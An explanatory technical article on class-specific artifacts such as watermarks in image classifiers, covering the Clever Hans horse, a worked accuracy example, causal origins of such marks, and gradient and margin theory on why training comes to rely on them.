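# Class-specific artifacts in image classifiers: how a mark found in only one class leads to right answers for the wrong reasons

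## What a class-specific artifact is, and when a prediction is right for the wrong reason

In image classification, an artifact is a feature of a picture that comes from how somebody made, collected or processed it, not from what it shows. Examples are a photographer's watermark, a coloured patch on the skin beside a mole, and the black frame that a program adds to make a picture square. An artifact is class-specific when it occurs only (or almost only) in pictures of one class in the training data. The classifier can then learn that the mark means the class. On further pictures from the same collection, this rule gives right answers for the wrong reason, and the usual accuracy test counts them as correct. The rule fails when the mark appears in a picture of something else.

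### Training, testing and heatmaps

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and computes a score for each class in a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers collect images, label each one, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average error on those images. The procedure gets no other guidance. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives no statement of what makes a bird a waterbird.

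A network with that many weights can memorise its training images, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it will classify new ones. Developers therefore set some of the collection aside before training starts. They use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and the test set to measure the chosen version's accuracy. Accuracy on these held-out images is a sound estimate of accuracy on new images only if the new images come from the same process as the old ones.

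A heatmap gives a partial view of what a prediction is based on. Usually laid over the original image, it shows how much each part of the image contributed to the score of a class. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common way to compute a heatmap, starts from the output score and works backward through the network. At each layer, it divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, until every pixel has a number. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) define the method so that the pixel numbers add up to the output score.

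If the bright region of a heatmap lies on a caption in the corner, something is probably wrong. But the map shows only a location, and it could look the same whether the network responds to the colour of a patch, its outline or the letters on it. Each heatmap also covers only one image. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, warn that even when a model relies on an artifact, the maps of some images look reasonable because those images do not contain it.

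### The horse

Researchers call a model whose correct answers rest on such a rule a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed to read, add, spell and know the calendar. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then mixed trials in which the questioner knew the right answer with trials in which nobody present did. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse read numerals off cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. To test addition, two people each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the result.

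Tests with large blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he certainly saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly did not. He was responding to head movements. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch his hoof, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the right number, which stopped him. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

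The exhibitions were a kind of accuracy test, but more of them would not have shown how the horse got its answers, because every questioner who knew the answer also supplied the cue. Pfungst learned what the horse was doing by changing only the cue, first hiding it and then putting it in the wrong place.

Hans is an imperfect comparison for classifiers, because the head movement accompanied every question and he had almost no other cue. A class-specific artifact usually appears in only a fraction of one class's images, so the classifier has to learn something else for the rest. A Clever Hans predictor may therefore be fairly good at its real task on most images.

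### Coverage, exclusivity and the empty group

A mark's coverage of a class is the share of that class's images that carry the mark, P(mark | class). Its exclusivity to the class is the share of marked images that belong to that class, P(class | mark), which is 100% for a strictly class-specific artifact. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a study of text classifiers, computes the same two quantities for patterns of words, under the names coverage and precision.

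Exclusivity depends on the sizes of the classes as well as on how often the mark appears in each. Suppose 200 images of class A and 1% of the images of class B carry a mark. If B has 1,000 images, exclusivity is 95%. If B has 100,000, it is 17%.

With two classes, A and B, and one mark, the images fall into four groups: A with the mark, A without it, B with it, and B without it. This division is standard in work on the subject. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), for instance, defines a group as any combination of a label and a value of the irrelevant attribute. When exclusivity is 100%, the group "B with the mark" is empty. Steinmann and colleagues describe such a case, a bird dataset in which a photographer's signature appears on some waterbird pictures but on no landbird pictures.

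Some definitions of spurious attributes fit class-specific artifacts badly. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, and its example is an attribute that occurs in two classes. But a mark found in only one class predicts that class without error wherever it appears in the data. Steinmann and colleagues raise a related objection to the survey's definition. They argue that strength cannot be the criterion, because a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. They define core features as those relevant to the task as its designers intend it, and call a correlation between the label and any other feature spurious.

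### A worked example

Suppose classes A and B have 1,000 images each, and 20% of the images in A have a mark that no image in B has. All 200 marked images are in A, so the mark is enough to identify their class. An unmarked image is harder to classify, because 800 of the unmarked images are in A and 1,000 are in B. Guessing B for these images is right 56% of the time.

Suppose a rule uses only the mark, predicting A where it is present and B elsewhere. It gets the 200 marked As and all 1,000 Bs right, which is 1,200 of 2,000 images, or 60%. For two classes of equal size and a coverage of c, the rule's accuracy is (1 + c)/2. At 20% coverage, this is too low for the rule to pass as a working classifier.

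A trained network would combine the mark with other features. Suppose one correctly classifies 90% of the unmarked images in each class and outputs A for every marked image. The held-out images come from the same collection as the training images, so they have the same make-up. The developers then deploy the network where 20% of the images in each class carry the mark.

| Group | Per 2,000 held-out images | Per 2,000 images in use | Share the network gets right |
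|---|---|---|---|
| A with the mark | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| A without the mark | 800 | 800 | 90% |
| B with the mark | 0 | 200 | 0% |
| B without the mark | 1,000 | 800 | 90% |

On held-out data, the network classifies 1,820 of 2,000 images correctly (91%). In use, it gets 1,640 right (82%). The whole drop comes from class B, where accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, while accuracy on class A stays at 92%.

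A second network ignores the mark and classifies 90% of all images correctly. On held-out data this is one percentage point lower than the first network's accuracy, so a developer who goes by validation accuracy will choose the network that uses the mark. In use, the second network still scores 90%. If 20% of the As still carry the mark, the network that uses it becomes the less accurate of the two once a little over 2% of the Bs carry it too.

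A larger held-out set would not help. Any two models that agree on the three groups with images have the same held-out accuracy, however they classify images from the empty one. A network that recognised all 200 marked As by their shape, and got 90% of everything else right whether marked or not, would also score 91%. Breaking the score down by group does not help either. For the model that relies on the mark, the worst-group accuracy, meaning the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 90% over the three groups with images, but zero once the empty group is counted.

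Delzer and Bender give the same explanation for why scores stay high through model selection and final evaluation: the validation and test splits often contain the same correlations as the training split. They also looked at the milder case in which the group has a few images, and found that having so few makes the choice between models unreliable. In our example, if 1% of Bs carry the mark, a held-out set of 200 Bs contains about two with the mark, and two extra errors are hard to distinguish from noise.

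### How a mark comes to sit in one class

Sometimes the source of an image affects both its appearance and its label. Suppose two hospitals contribute X-rays, and the one that receives the seriously ill patients prints its initials on the film. Delzer and Bender cite a pneumonia classifier that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

In other cases the mark is a consequence of the label. For example, a doctor treats a patient's condition and the treatment is visible in the picture, or a doctor suspects that a growth is dangerous and draws a line around it before photographing it. Such a mark can be highly exclusive to one class even when the images are collected without mistakes, because doctors do not usually treat people for conditions they do not have.

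Class-specific artifacts can also arise by accident during collection, as when someone takes pictures of class A from a website that stamps its pictures and finds pictures of class B elsewhere. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes this kind of artifact, a watermark that "happens to be present in one class". Luck can also produce class-specific marks if they are rare. If five pictures in a balanced two-class dataset share a mark unrelated to the classes, the probability that all five are in the same class is 1/16, so about six in a hundred such marks would be class-specific. But when 200 pictures in one class carry a mark and none in the other do, the cause is something in how people gathered the pictures, not luck.

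In the strict causal sense, a confounder is a common cause, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. Only the common-source route contains one, and there the confounder is the hospital, not the initials on the film. Similarly, in the causal graph in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020), an unobserved confounder influences both the label and the background of the image. When the label causes the mark, the causes form a chain with no common cause. Steinmann and colleagues use such a chain, A → B → C, to argue that dealing with confounders need not remove every shortcut. Accidents of collection are often cases of selection, in which an item enters the sample only if it meets a condition that depends on both the label and the irrelevant feature. For example, a collector might accept stamped pictures of class A and reject stamped pictures of class B.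 Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues distinguish selection from confounding in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021).

These assignments depend on how we define the label. If the label is the entry in the hospital's database and not the disease, then the disease causes both the label and the treatment, so the disease is a confounder after all.

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "confounder" more loosely, to mean the irrelevant feature itself. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) explicitly applies the term to any variable that creates a spurious correlation, such as the sea behind an animal. Delzer and Bender give every image a "confounder label" that records whether a watermark or a similar feature is present. Steinmann and colleagues recommend calling such features "shortcuts" and reserving "confounder" for common causes. "Artifact" has the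 advantage of implying nothing about how the feature came to be correlated with the class.

How a mark came to appear in only one class affects whether it remains predictive after training. A sign of treatment still accompanies the disease wherever doctors treat it the same way, but a hospital's initials stop being informative at other hospitals. A stamp introduced by careless data collection may be useless from the first day the classifier is used.

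### Neighbouring problems

Many well-known examples of spurious correlation involve a cue in every class. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) describes four types of spurious correlation. The most studied is "one-to-one", in which each label goes with its own value of the attribute. The usual example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits colored by class. The correlation is weaker in bird photographs, where most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land.

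A background of this kind can have a higher correlation with the class than a class-specific mark does. Suppose a background appears in 75% of the pictures of A and 25% of those of B. Its correlation coefficient with the class is 0.5, and a rule based on it alone is right 75% of the time. The mark in the worked example has a coefficient of 0.33, and a rule based on it is right 60% of the time. But the training data contain 250 pictures of B that contradict the background rule, and none that contradict the rule about the mark. A misleading background can also push predictions in either direction, but a class-specific mark pushes them only toward its own class.

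In the usual backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images of various classes and changes their labels to a target class, so that the trained model outputs the target whenever the trigger appears. *This looks more like that* (2021) distinguishes backdoors from Clever Hans artifacts by intention, since a backdoor involves deliberately modifying both the image and the label, while a Clever Hans artifact gets into the data unintentionally. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) add that the model also has to learn something different. On an image with a changed label, only the trigger points to the target class, so the model must learn to let it override the visible content. A class-specific artifact nearly always appears next to genuine features of its class, so they expect it to have a much weaker influence. The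 attacker also adds wrongly labelled examples of what a class-specific artifact leaves missing from the data, namely images of other classes that carry the mark. Steinmann and colleagues nevertheless treat triggers as spurious features that come from hostile sampling, and the distinction is less clear when an attacker plants a mark in one class and leaves the labels alone.

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered, often invisibly, to make a particular model err. It can be distinguished from an artifact by where the pattern comes from. An attacker works out an adversarial pattern from a model and need not have touched the training data, whereas an artifact is in the training images. This distinction is safer than the one Anders and colleagues draw, that an adversarial alteration is made for a single image and has no effect on others. Theirs is too strong because some patterns,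 called universal perturbations, each mislead a model on many images. Steinmann and colleagues mention methods that use them.

Leakage means training on information that will not be available when the model has to predict. One form comes from how developers split the data. If photographs of one patient land in both the training and the test set, the model can score well by recognising the patient. Splitting by patient prevents this, but it doesn't remove a class-specific mark, which still appears in both sets. The other form comes from the features and overlaps with class-specific artifacts. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes a medical dataset that still contained patient numbers, which correlated strongly with whether the tumour was malignant. A visible sign of treatment is leakage if the classifier's job is to find patients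 who have not yet been treated, but a photographer's watermark generally is not, because it can also be present at prediction time.

### Defining a wrong reason

A class-specific artifact is a property of a dataset, and a classifier trained on that dataset may or may not use it. Steinmann and colleagues use the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the spurious correlation. For example, in a standard collection of sentence pairs that Ravuru and Srivastava studied, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86, but we can't tell from this ratio whether a model trained on the collection relies on the word. When they edited such patterns out of the sentences and kept the meaning, they found that one language model's predictions depended on nine of the ten patterns they tested and another's on six, even though both models had trained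 on the same data.

The edits suggest defining a correct prediction as right for the wrong reason if changing only the artifact would change the prediction. Veitch and colleagues state the corresponding requirement for a whole model. Let Z be information that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be what the input would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, except in cases of probability zero. For a watermark, z is "present" and z′ is "absent", so a counterfactually invariant model gives the same output with or without the watermark.

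Nobody observes both versions of a natural text or scene, so Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions that an invariant model must satisfy on ordinary data. If the label causes the features, for example, the model's outputs must be independent of Z within each class. They stress that satisfying such a condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. If an artifact is strictly class-specific, the condition can't be checked in class B, because there are no marked Bs to compare with the unmarked ones.

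Small local marks are easy to edit. In an insertion test, an experimenter adds the artifact to images of other classes, leaves everything else unchanged, and counts how many predictions change. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on one picture of a car. They pasted in the source tag from a dataset's horse photographs, and an older type of classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

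Erasing the mark is a weaker test than inserting it, as the worked example shows. The network outputs A on all 200 marked As. If the marks are erased and it does as well on these pictures as on other unmarked ones, it still gets 180 right. Read strictly, the definition counts only 20 of the 200 correct answers as right for the wrong reason. Yet the network would have output A on any marked picture, whatever the picture showed. The other 180 answers had two sufficient grounds, the mark and the rest of the picture, so erasing the mark did not change them. (Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination.) If the mark is added to the 1,000 unmarked Bs, the 900 that the network had classified correctly all change to A. One remedy is to apply the definition to the model's behaviour over many images, including images of the other class. Another is to measure the score as well as the winning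 class, because a mark can add a good deal to a score that was already high enough to win. Ravuru and Srivastava do this by recording how far the probability of the suspect label falls after each edit.

The condition that only the artifact changes also needs care. Painting over a watermark may leave a smudge that the network reacts to. When the artifact is a sign of treatment, the counterfactual could be the same photograph with the object painted out, or a photograph of the same patient if no doctor had treated him, in which his body might also look different. We can apply the definition only after specifying which of these Z stands for.

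### Hard cases

Depending on a feature does not by itself mean that a classifier is right for the wrong reason, since a good horse classifier also changes its output when someone replaces the horse with a cow. The definition works for watermarks because almost everyone agrees that a watermark isn't part of what makes an image a picture of a horse. People disagree, or should disagree, about other features.

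When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps of a horse classifier by similarity, one group centred on the animal and its rider, and another on wooden hurdles and similar equipment. Unlike a watermark, a hurdle is part of the photographed scene, and horses do jump over hurdles. A hurdle is as good a reason as a horse if the task is to find pictures of equestrian sport. But the benchmark task was to say whether a picture contains a horse, and a classifier that relies on hurdles will report horses on an empty course. The counterfactual test gives the same result for both tasks, so we need to know the task to judge whether the dependence is a fault.

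*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly cites networks that told wolves from huskies mainly by snow in the picture, and a competition-winning classifier that recognised boats by water and trains by rails. Rails are excellent evidence of a train, but they are also there when the train is not. Steinmann and colleagues add that anyone who wanted to sort their bird pictures by habitat would count the background as relevant and the bird's own features as spurious. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave each analyst to judge what is spurious for each use, and Anders and colleagues say that expectations and expert knowledge often decide whether a feature is an artifact or a harmless aid.

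It seems hard to define a spurious correlation without referring to the intended task. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls a correlation spurious if it occurs in development and not in deployment. This is practical, but a watermark that stayed on one class forever would never count as spurious, and the same model would be sound in one building and unsound in the next. Another definition counts any correlation as spurious if there is no causal link between the two things. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) offers a counterexample to treating all such correlations as useless. The tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither affects the other, but their relationship is stable enough to predict with. The counterfactual test can separate the question of what a model depends on, which an experiment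 can answer, from the question of whether the model should depend on it.

The harm from relying on an artifact can depend on where the classifier is used. A classifier that recognises a disease by the equipment used to treat it may be adequate for counting past cases in an archive. In an emergency room, it would miss the patients who matter most, because they have not yet been treated.

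## Theory: why training picks up a feature found in only one class

The worked example assumed a network that already used the mark. Logistic regression is the simplest classifier that could learn to use it, and its equations are short enough to show how the mark's weight changes during training.

### The gradient for the mark's weight

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Let x be a core signal, a number that is usually positive for images of class A and negative for images of class B. Let a be 1 if an image carries the mark and 0 if it does not. The model's score is wx + va + b, where w and v are weights and b is a constant. The predicted probability that the image belongs to class A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

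Training reduces the cross-entropy loss L, which is −log p for an image of A and −log(1 − p) for an image of B, averaged over all N training images. Gradient descent computes the slope of this average with respect to each weight (the gradient) and moves the weight a small step downhill. For a single image, the slope with respect to the score is p − 1 if the image is in A and p if it is in B. Changing v alters the score only where a = 1, so unmarked images drop out of the gradient for v. If all marked images are in A, this leaves

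∂L/∂v = −(1/N) × [sum of (1 − p) over the marked As].

Since p never reaches 1, this derivative is negative for all values of w, v and b. Every step of gradient descent therefore increases v, though the steps shrink as p approaches 1. A penalty on large weights can stop the growth. With the usual penalty of (λ/2)v², v settles where λv equals the sum of (1 − p) over the marked images, divided by N.

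In the worked example, 200 of 2,000 images carry the mark. If all weights start at zero, p is 0.5 for every image and the gradient for v is −0.05. If x is +1 for every A and −1 for every B, the gradient for w, the core weight, is −0.5. At first, w therefore grows ten times as fast as v, but v also grows from the first step.

If some Bs carry the mark, a second term appears with the opposite sign:

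∂L/∂v = (1/N) × [sum of p over the marked Bs − sum of (1 − p) over the marked As].

With ten marked Bs, the initial gradient is −0.0475, which is hardly different. But as v grows, p rises towards 1 on the marked Bs while 1 − p shrinks on the marked As, so the ten marked Bs can eventually balance the 200 marked As. This happens when the probabilities of the 210 marked images add up to 200, an average of 95%. If the model had no core signal, v + b would stop at log 20, or about 3. When only As carry the mark, v has no such stopping point.

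With more than two classes, each class has its own weight for the mark. By the same derivation, training increases the weight for class A and decreases the weight for every other class. The derivation also applies to the last layer of most neural network classifiers, which is a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers compute. If one of those features responds only to the mark, its weight for class A grows. The derivation does not show whether the earlier layers will produce such a feature.

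### The rotating decision line

Anders and colleagues illustrate the effect in two dimensions. Their classes A and B are separated along the vertical axis, and a logistic regression trained for 25 passes through the data learns a horizontal decision line midway between them. They then shift some of the A points to the right, to represent the artifact, and train again. The new line is tilted, though every training point is still on its correct side. A point from class B that moved far enough to the right would now cross the line and be classified as A, even though its height, the real signal, had not changed.

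They next compute the average shift between marked and unmarked As, add it to some of the Bs and continue training. The line returns almost to where it was without the artifact. Adding the shift puts examples into the empty group, which creates the opposing term. Because they chose the positions of the points themselves, we can't learn anything about real images from the size of the tilt. But the demonstration shows that either line can give perfect training accuracy.

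### Why a growing weight may not matter in the end

The sign of the gradient shows that v grows, but the other weights grow as well, so the finished classifier may not rely much on the mark. If a straight boundary can separate the training images perfectly (linearly separable data), doubling all the weights of a separating model lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Without a penalty, the weights therefore grow for as long as training continues. Predictions depend only on the direction of the weight vector, which here means the size of v relative to the other weights.

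Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this direction goes. For any linearly separable dataset, a loss such as cross-entropy and a small enough step size, it tends to that of the largest-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training images. Equivalently, this is the smallest weight vector that gives every A a score of at least 1 and every B a score of at most −1. (The theorem treats the constant b as one more weight to keep small. It is also specific to gradient descent, and adaptive methods such as Adam can lead elsewhere.)

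The largest-margin weight vector is a sum of the training images' input vectors, each scaled by a multiplier that is zero or positive, with a plus sign for class A and a minus sign for class B. Only the support vectors, the images nearest the boundary, can have a multiplier above zero. Each marked image adds its multiplier to the mark's coordinate, and unmarked images add nothing. So v is the sum of the multipliers of the marked support vectors, and it is zero if no marked image is a support vector.

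Suppose the model has no b, every unmarked A has x = 1, and every B has x = −1. If the marked As are easy, with x = 2, then w = 1 and v = 0 satisfy all the conditions, and the best separator gives the mark no weight. If the marked As are hard, with x = 0.2, a separator that used only x would need w = 5. With the mark, w = 1 and v = 0.8 are enough, and the distance from the boundary to the nearest image rises from 0.2 to 0.78. A new picture of B with x = −0.5 then scores −0.5 without the mark, which is correct, and +0.3 with it, which is wrong.

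In the easy case, v shrinks relative to w even though v can only increase, because v approaches a finite limit while w keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The ratio of v to w falls extremely slowly because, once v is near its limit, halving the ratio requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. By then the loss is tiny, and a developer would normally have stopped training long before.

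More recent work is consistent with this account. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that late in training on separable data, the norm of the weights grows while their direction slowly rotates. *Position* (2026) cites Lyu and Li's extension of the account to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Lyu and Li also saw margins continue to grow in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs.

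### Statistical and geometric skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers use the background even when the object alone determines the label. In their simplest dataset, the core feature equals the label, and a spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction p of the images and contradicts it in the rest. For any p below 1, the largest-margin separator ignores the spurious feature. But a model trained by gradient descent for a finite time still relied on that feature, and relied on it more heavily when p was higher.

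They call the cause statistical skew. In the first steps every image has about the same loss, so the weight on the spurious feature moves in proportion to 2p − 1, the fraction of images where that feature agrees with the label minus the fraction where it contradicts it. Later steps could undo this, but by then the gradients are very small. For data in which the largest-margin separator ignores the spurious feature, they prove that the ratio of the spurious feature's contribution to the core feature's contribution after time t is at most proportional to log(p/(1 − p))/log t. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 roughly doubles that bound.

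One experiment tested this in neural networks, starting from a dataset where the spurious feature agreed with the label in half the images and contradicted it in the other half. The agreeing images were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplicating images does not move the largest-margin separator, so any extra reliance on the feature must come from the skewed counts. Networks trained on the skewed set were less robust to changes in the spurious feature, both on digits and on small photographs.

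The theorem covers a spurious feature that occurs in both classes, so it doesn't apply to a class-specific mark. But early training pushes up the mark's weight v in a similar way. With equal classes and coverage c, the first step increases v by c/4 times the step size. The later correction is weaker because no images contradict the mark and pull v back down, so only growth in the other weights can dilute its effect.

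Geometric skew affects the largest-margin separator. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a separator built on core features needs larger weights as the number of training images grows, and they suspect this is because larger samples contain more hard images. Core features therefore need much smaller weights to classify only the few images that contradict the spurious feature than to classify all the training images. The solution with the smallest weights uses the spurious feature to classify the majority and fits core weights mainly to the minority. If r is the weight size needed for the minority divided by the size needed for all the images, and the spurious feature takes the values ±1, the spurious feature's weight in the largest-margin separator is at least 1 − 2√r. For r = 0.04, that weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the feature lowers the score of an image with a margin of 1 by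 at least 1.2 and flips the prediction.

This saving is usually smaller for a class-specific mark. At 20% coverage, the core features must still separate the 1,800 of 2,000 images that lack the mark, and weights that do this will probably classify most of the marked images correctly too. The saving is large only if some of the hardest images carry the mark. At 100% coverage, however, the mark alone separates the classes.

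### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation in deep networks

A deep network can learn curved boundaries and build its own features, so the argument about straight boundaries is not enough to predict which features it will use. The theorems below concern features that vary in both classes, not marks that are absent from one. How far each theorem extends to such marks depends on its conditions.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature. One of their datasets has a one-piece feature and a two-piece feature, either of which determines the label, along with many coordinates of pure noise. They prove that a network with one hidden layer soon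 gives almost all its weight to the one-piece feature, while its weights on the two-piece feature hardly move from their random starting values. The proof requires the hinge loss (a relative of cross-entropy), a particular scale for the starting weights, and a number of samples within a certain range.

Their experiments go further than the theorem. They stacked pictures so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 always with a truck. Four standard image networks learned only the digits. Swapping the vehicles at random between pictures had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, even though one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when only the vehicles distinguished the classes. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the class correctly 95% of the time and the complex features always did. Small networks relied only on the simple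 feature and stayed at about 95% test accuracy, even after a search over training settings.

A watermark that is always in the same corner is simple in this sense, since a weighted sum of pixels can detect it, while one that moves around the picture is less simple. But the simple features in these experiments classified nearly every image correctly, and a mark at 20% coverage classifies only 60% correctly on its own, so the extreme result, in which the network does not use the core feature, should not be expected at low coverage. Shah and colleagues present the link to real spurious features as a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because the field has no general definition of a feature, and they offer a rigorous definition for networks with a single hidden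 layer.

Once a network classifies an image confidently by one feature, 1 − p is close to zero, and the image contributes almost nothing to learning its other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features prevent a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. Its analysis assumes that images of the same class point in broadly the same direction and images of different classes do not. Under this assumption, larger inputs and more frequent classes reach a given confidence sooner. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a two-dimensional example with a network of 500 hidden units. Shifting the points slightly makes the classes separable along the horizontal axis alone, and the network then ignores the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay,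 dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

For a class-specific mark, starvation can work in either direction. If the network learns the mark first, it stops learning the core features from the marked images, which at 20% coverage are a tenth of the training images. If it learns the core features first, p is already high on the marked images, so the gradient for v is small. An image that the core features put at p = 0.95 contributes 0.05 to that gradient, while one at 0.60 contributes 0.40, eight times as much. The mark is at a disadvantage here because it appears in only some images of class A, while the core features appear in all of them.

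### Margins and memorised noise

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) modify the four-point dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues by multiplying the shortcut by a large factor B and adding many coordinates of random noise. With 1,000 training samples, 300 dimensions, B = 10 and a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, a linear model reached 100% training accuracy. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, even though another input gave the label exactly.

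Because the shortcut has a large scale, a small weight on it produces a large score. That score misclassifies the samples in which the shortcut is wrong, which Puli and colleagues call the leftover group, and the model corrects these errors by memorising the samples' noise. With enough dimensions, noise weights tuned to a few samples raise those samples' scores a lot and barely change the others. Using the shortcut and noise together takes smaller weights than using the core feature, so cross-entropy training, which tends towards large margins, moves towards them.

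They proved that this happens with high probability if the sample is large enough, the leftover group makes up less than a tenth of it, the number of dimensions is high relative to the size of that group, and B is large enough. The model doesn't need more parameters than training samples. They also proved that when there are fewer dimensions than samples, a classifier with the same margin on every sample would use only the core feature. On this account, the problem is the preference for the largest minimum margin, which doesn't limit how unequal the margins are.

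For a class-specific mark, the leftover group corresponds to the unmarked images of A. If the classes are equal in size, this group makes up less than a tenth of the data only when more than 80% of A's images carry the mark. At 20% coverage, it makes up 40% of the data, which is far too much for the theorem to apply. The comparison is rough because the theorem's shortcut, when reversed, indicates class B, whereas the absence of a mark is only weak evidence for either class.

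### Predictivity and availability

The factor B has little to do with how well the shortcut predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate the two in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's predictivity is how often it gives the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. They vary availability by amplifying a feature or burying it under layers of nonlinear transformation, then measure how much more a network relies on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would.

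When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. It also appeared when ResNet-18, a standard image network, classified pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the class. The network favoured the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the class better.

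Linear models showed little of this bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose model was linear. The results differ because the classes in the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues overlap. The loss therefore has a minimum at finite weights, and amplifying an input only shrinks its weight by the same factor. In separable data, the loss has no such minimum, and the margin depends on the scale of each input.

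The theory for nonlinear networks uses the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs that approximately governs the training of very wide networks. Let α be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity. A two-layer network with the common ReLU activation is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, so enough amplification can outweigh lower predictivity. The proof assumes tightly clustered classes and an approximate kernel, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative. The proof establishes which feature the bias favours but gives little indication of how strongly.

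*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) develops the kernel approach, mainly for linear networks. In its experiments, the measure of availability rose when the shortcut agreed with the label more often, so availability and agreement with the label are not independent in practice. In bird photographs with two shortcuts, one learned faster than the birds and one more slowly, the measure could not detect the slower one. It could easily miss a rare mark in the same way if the backgrounds in the dataset also help predict the class.

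### What to expect in an experiment

The penalised logistic regression at the start of the section gives rough sizes for some of these effects. Suppose the classes are equally large, λ is 0.01, and the rest of the picture gives every marked image the same fixed probability of A before the mark counts. Solving for v gives the factor by which the mark multiplies the odds of class A:

| Coverage of A | Rest of the picture gives p = 0.50 | Rest of the picture gives p = 0.95 |
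|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 17 | 2.6 |

Under every account above, reliance should therefore rise with coverage. The accounts have no common threshold, though several of the more dramatic results require a shortcut that works on most images. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested a related prediction on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They assigned each class one of 22 image-compression settings and varied the share of the class's images compressed with that setting. As the share rose, the networks became more sensitive to compression, but accuracy on the original test images did not drop noticeably when the correlation was weak. Many classes shared a setting, however, so this was not a class-specific artifact.

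A simple, prominent mark should have more effect than an intricate or faint one. In the penalised model, spreading the mark over four inputs instead of one, or doubling its brightness, has exactly the same effect as quadrupling its coverage. Deep networks may not follow this rule, but it suggests that an experiment that varies only coverage could give quite different results for a small tag and a large frame.

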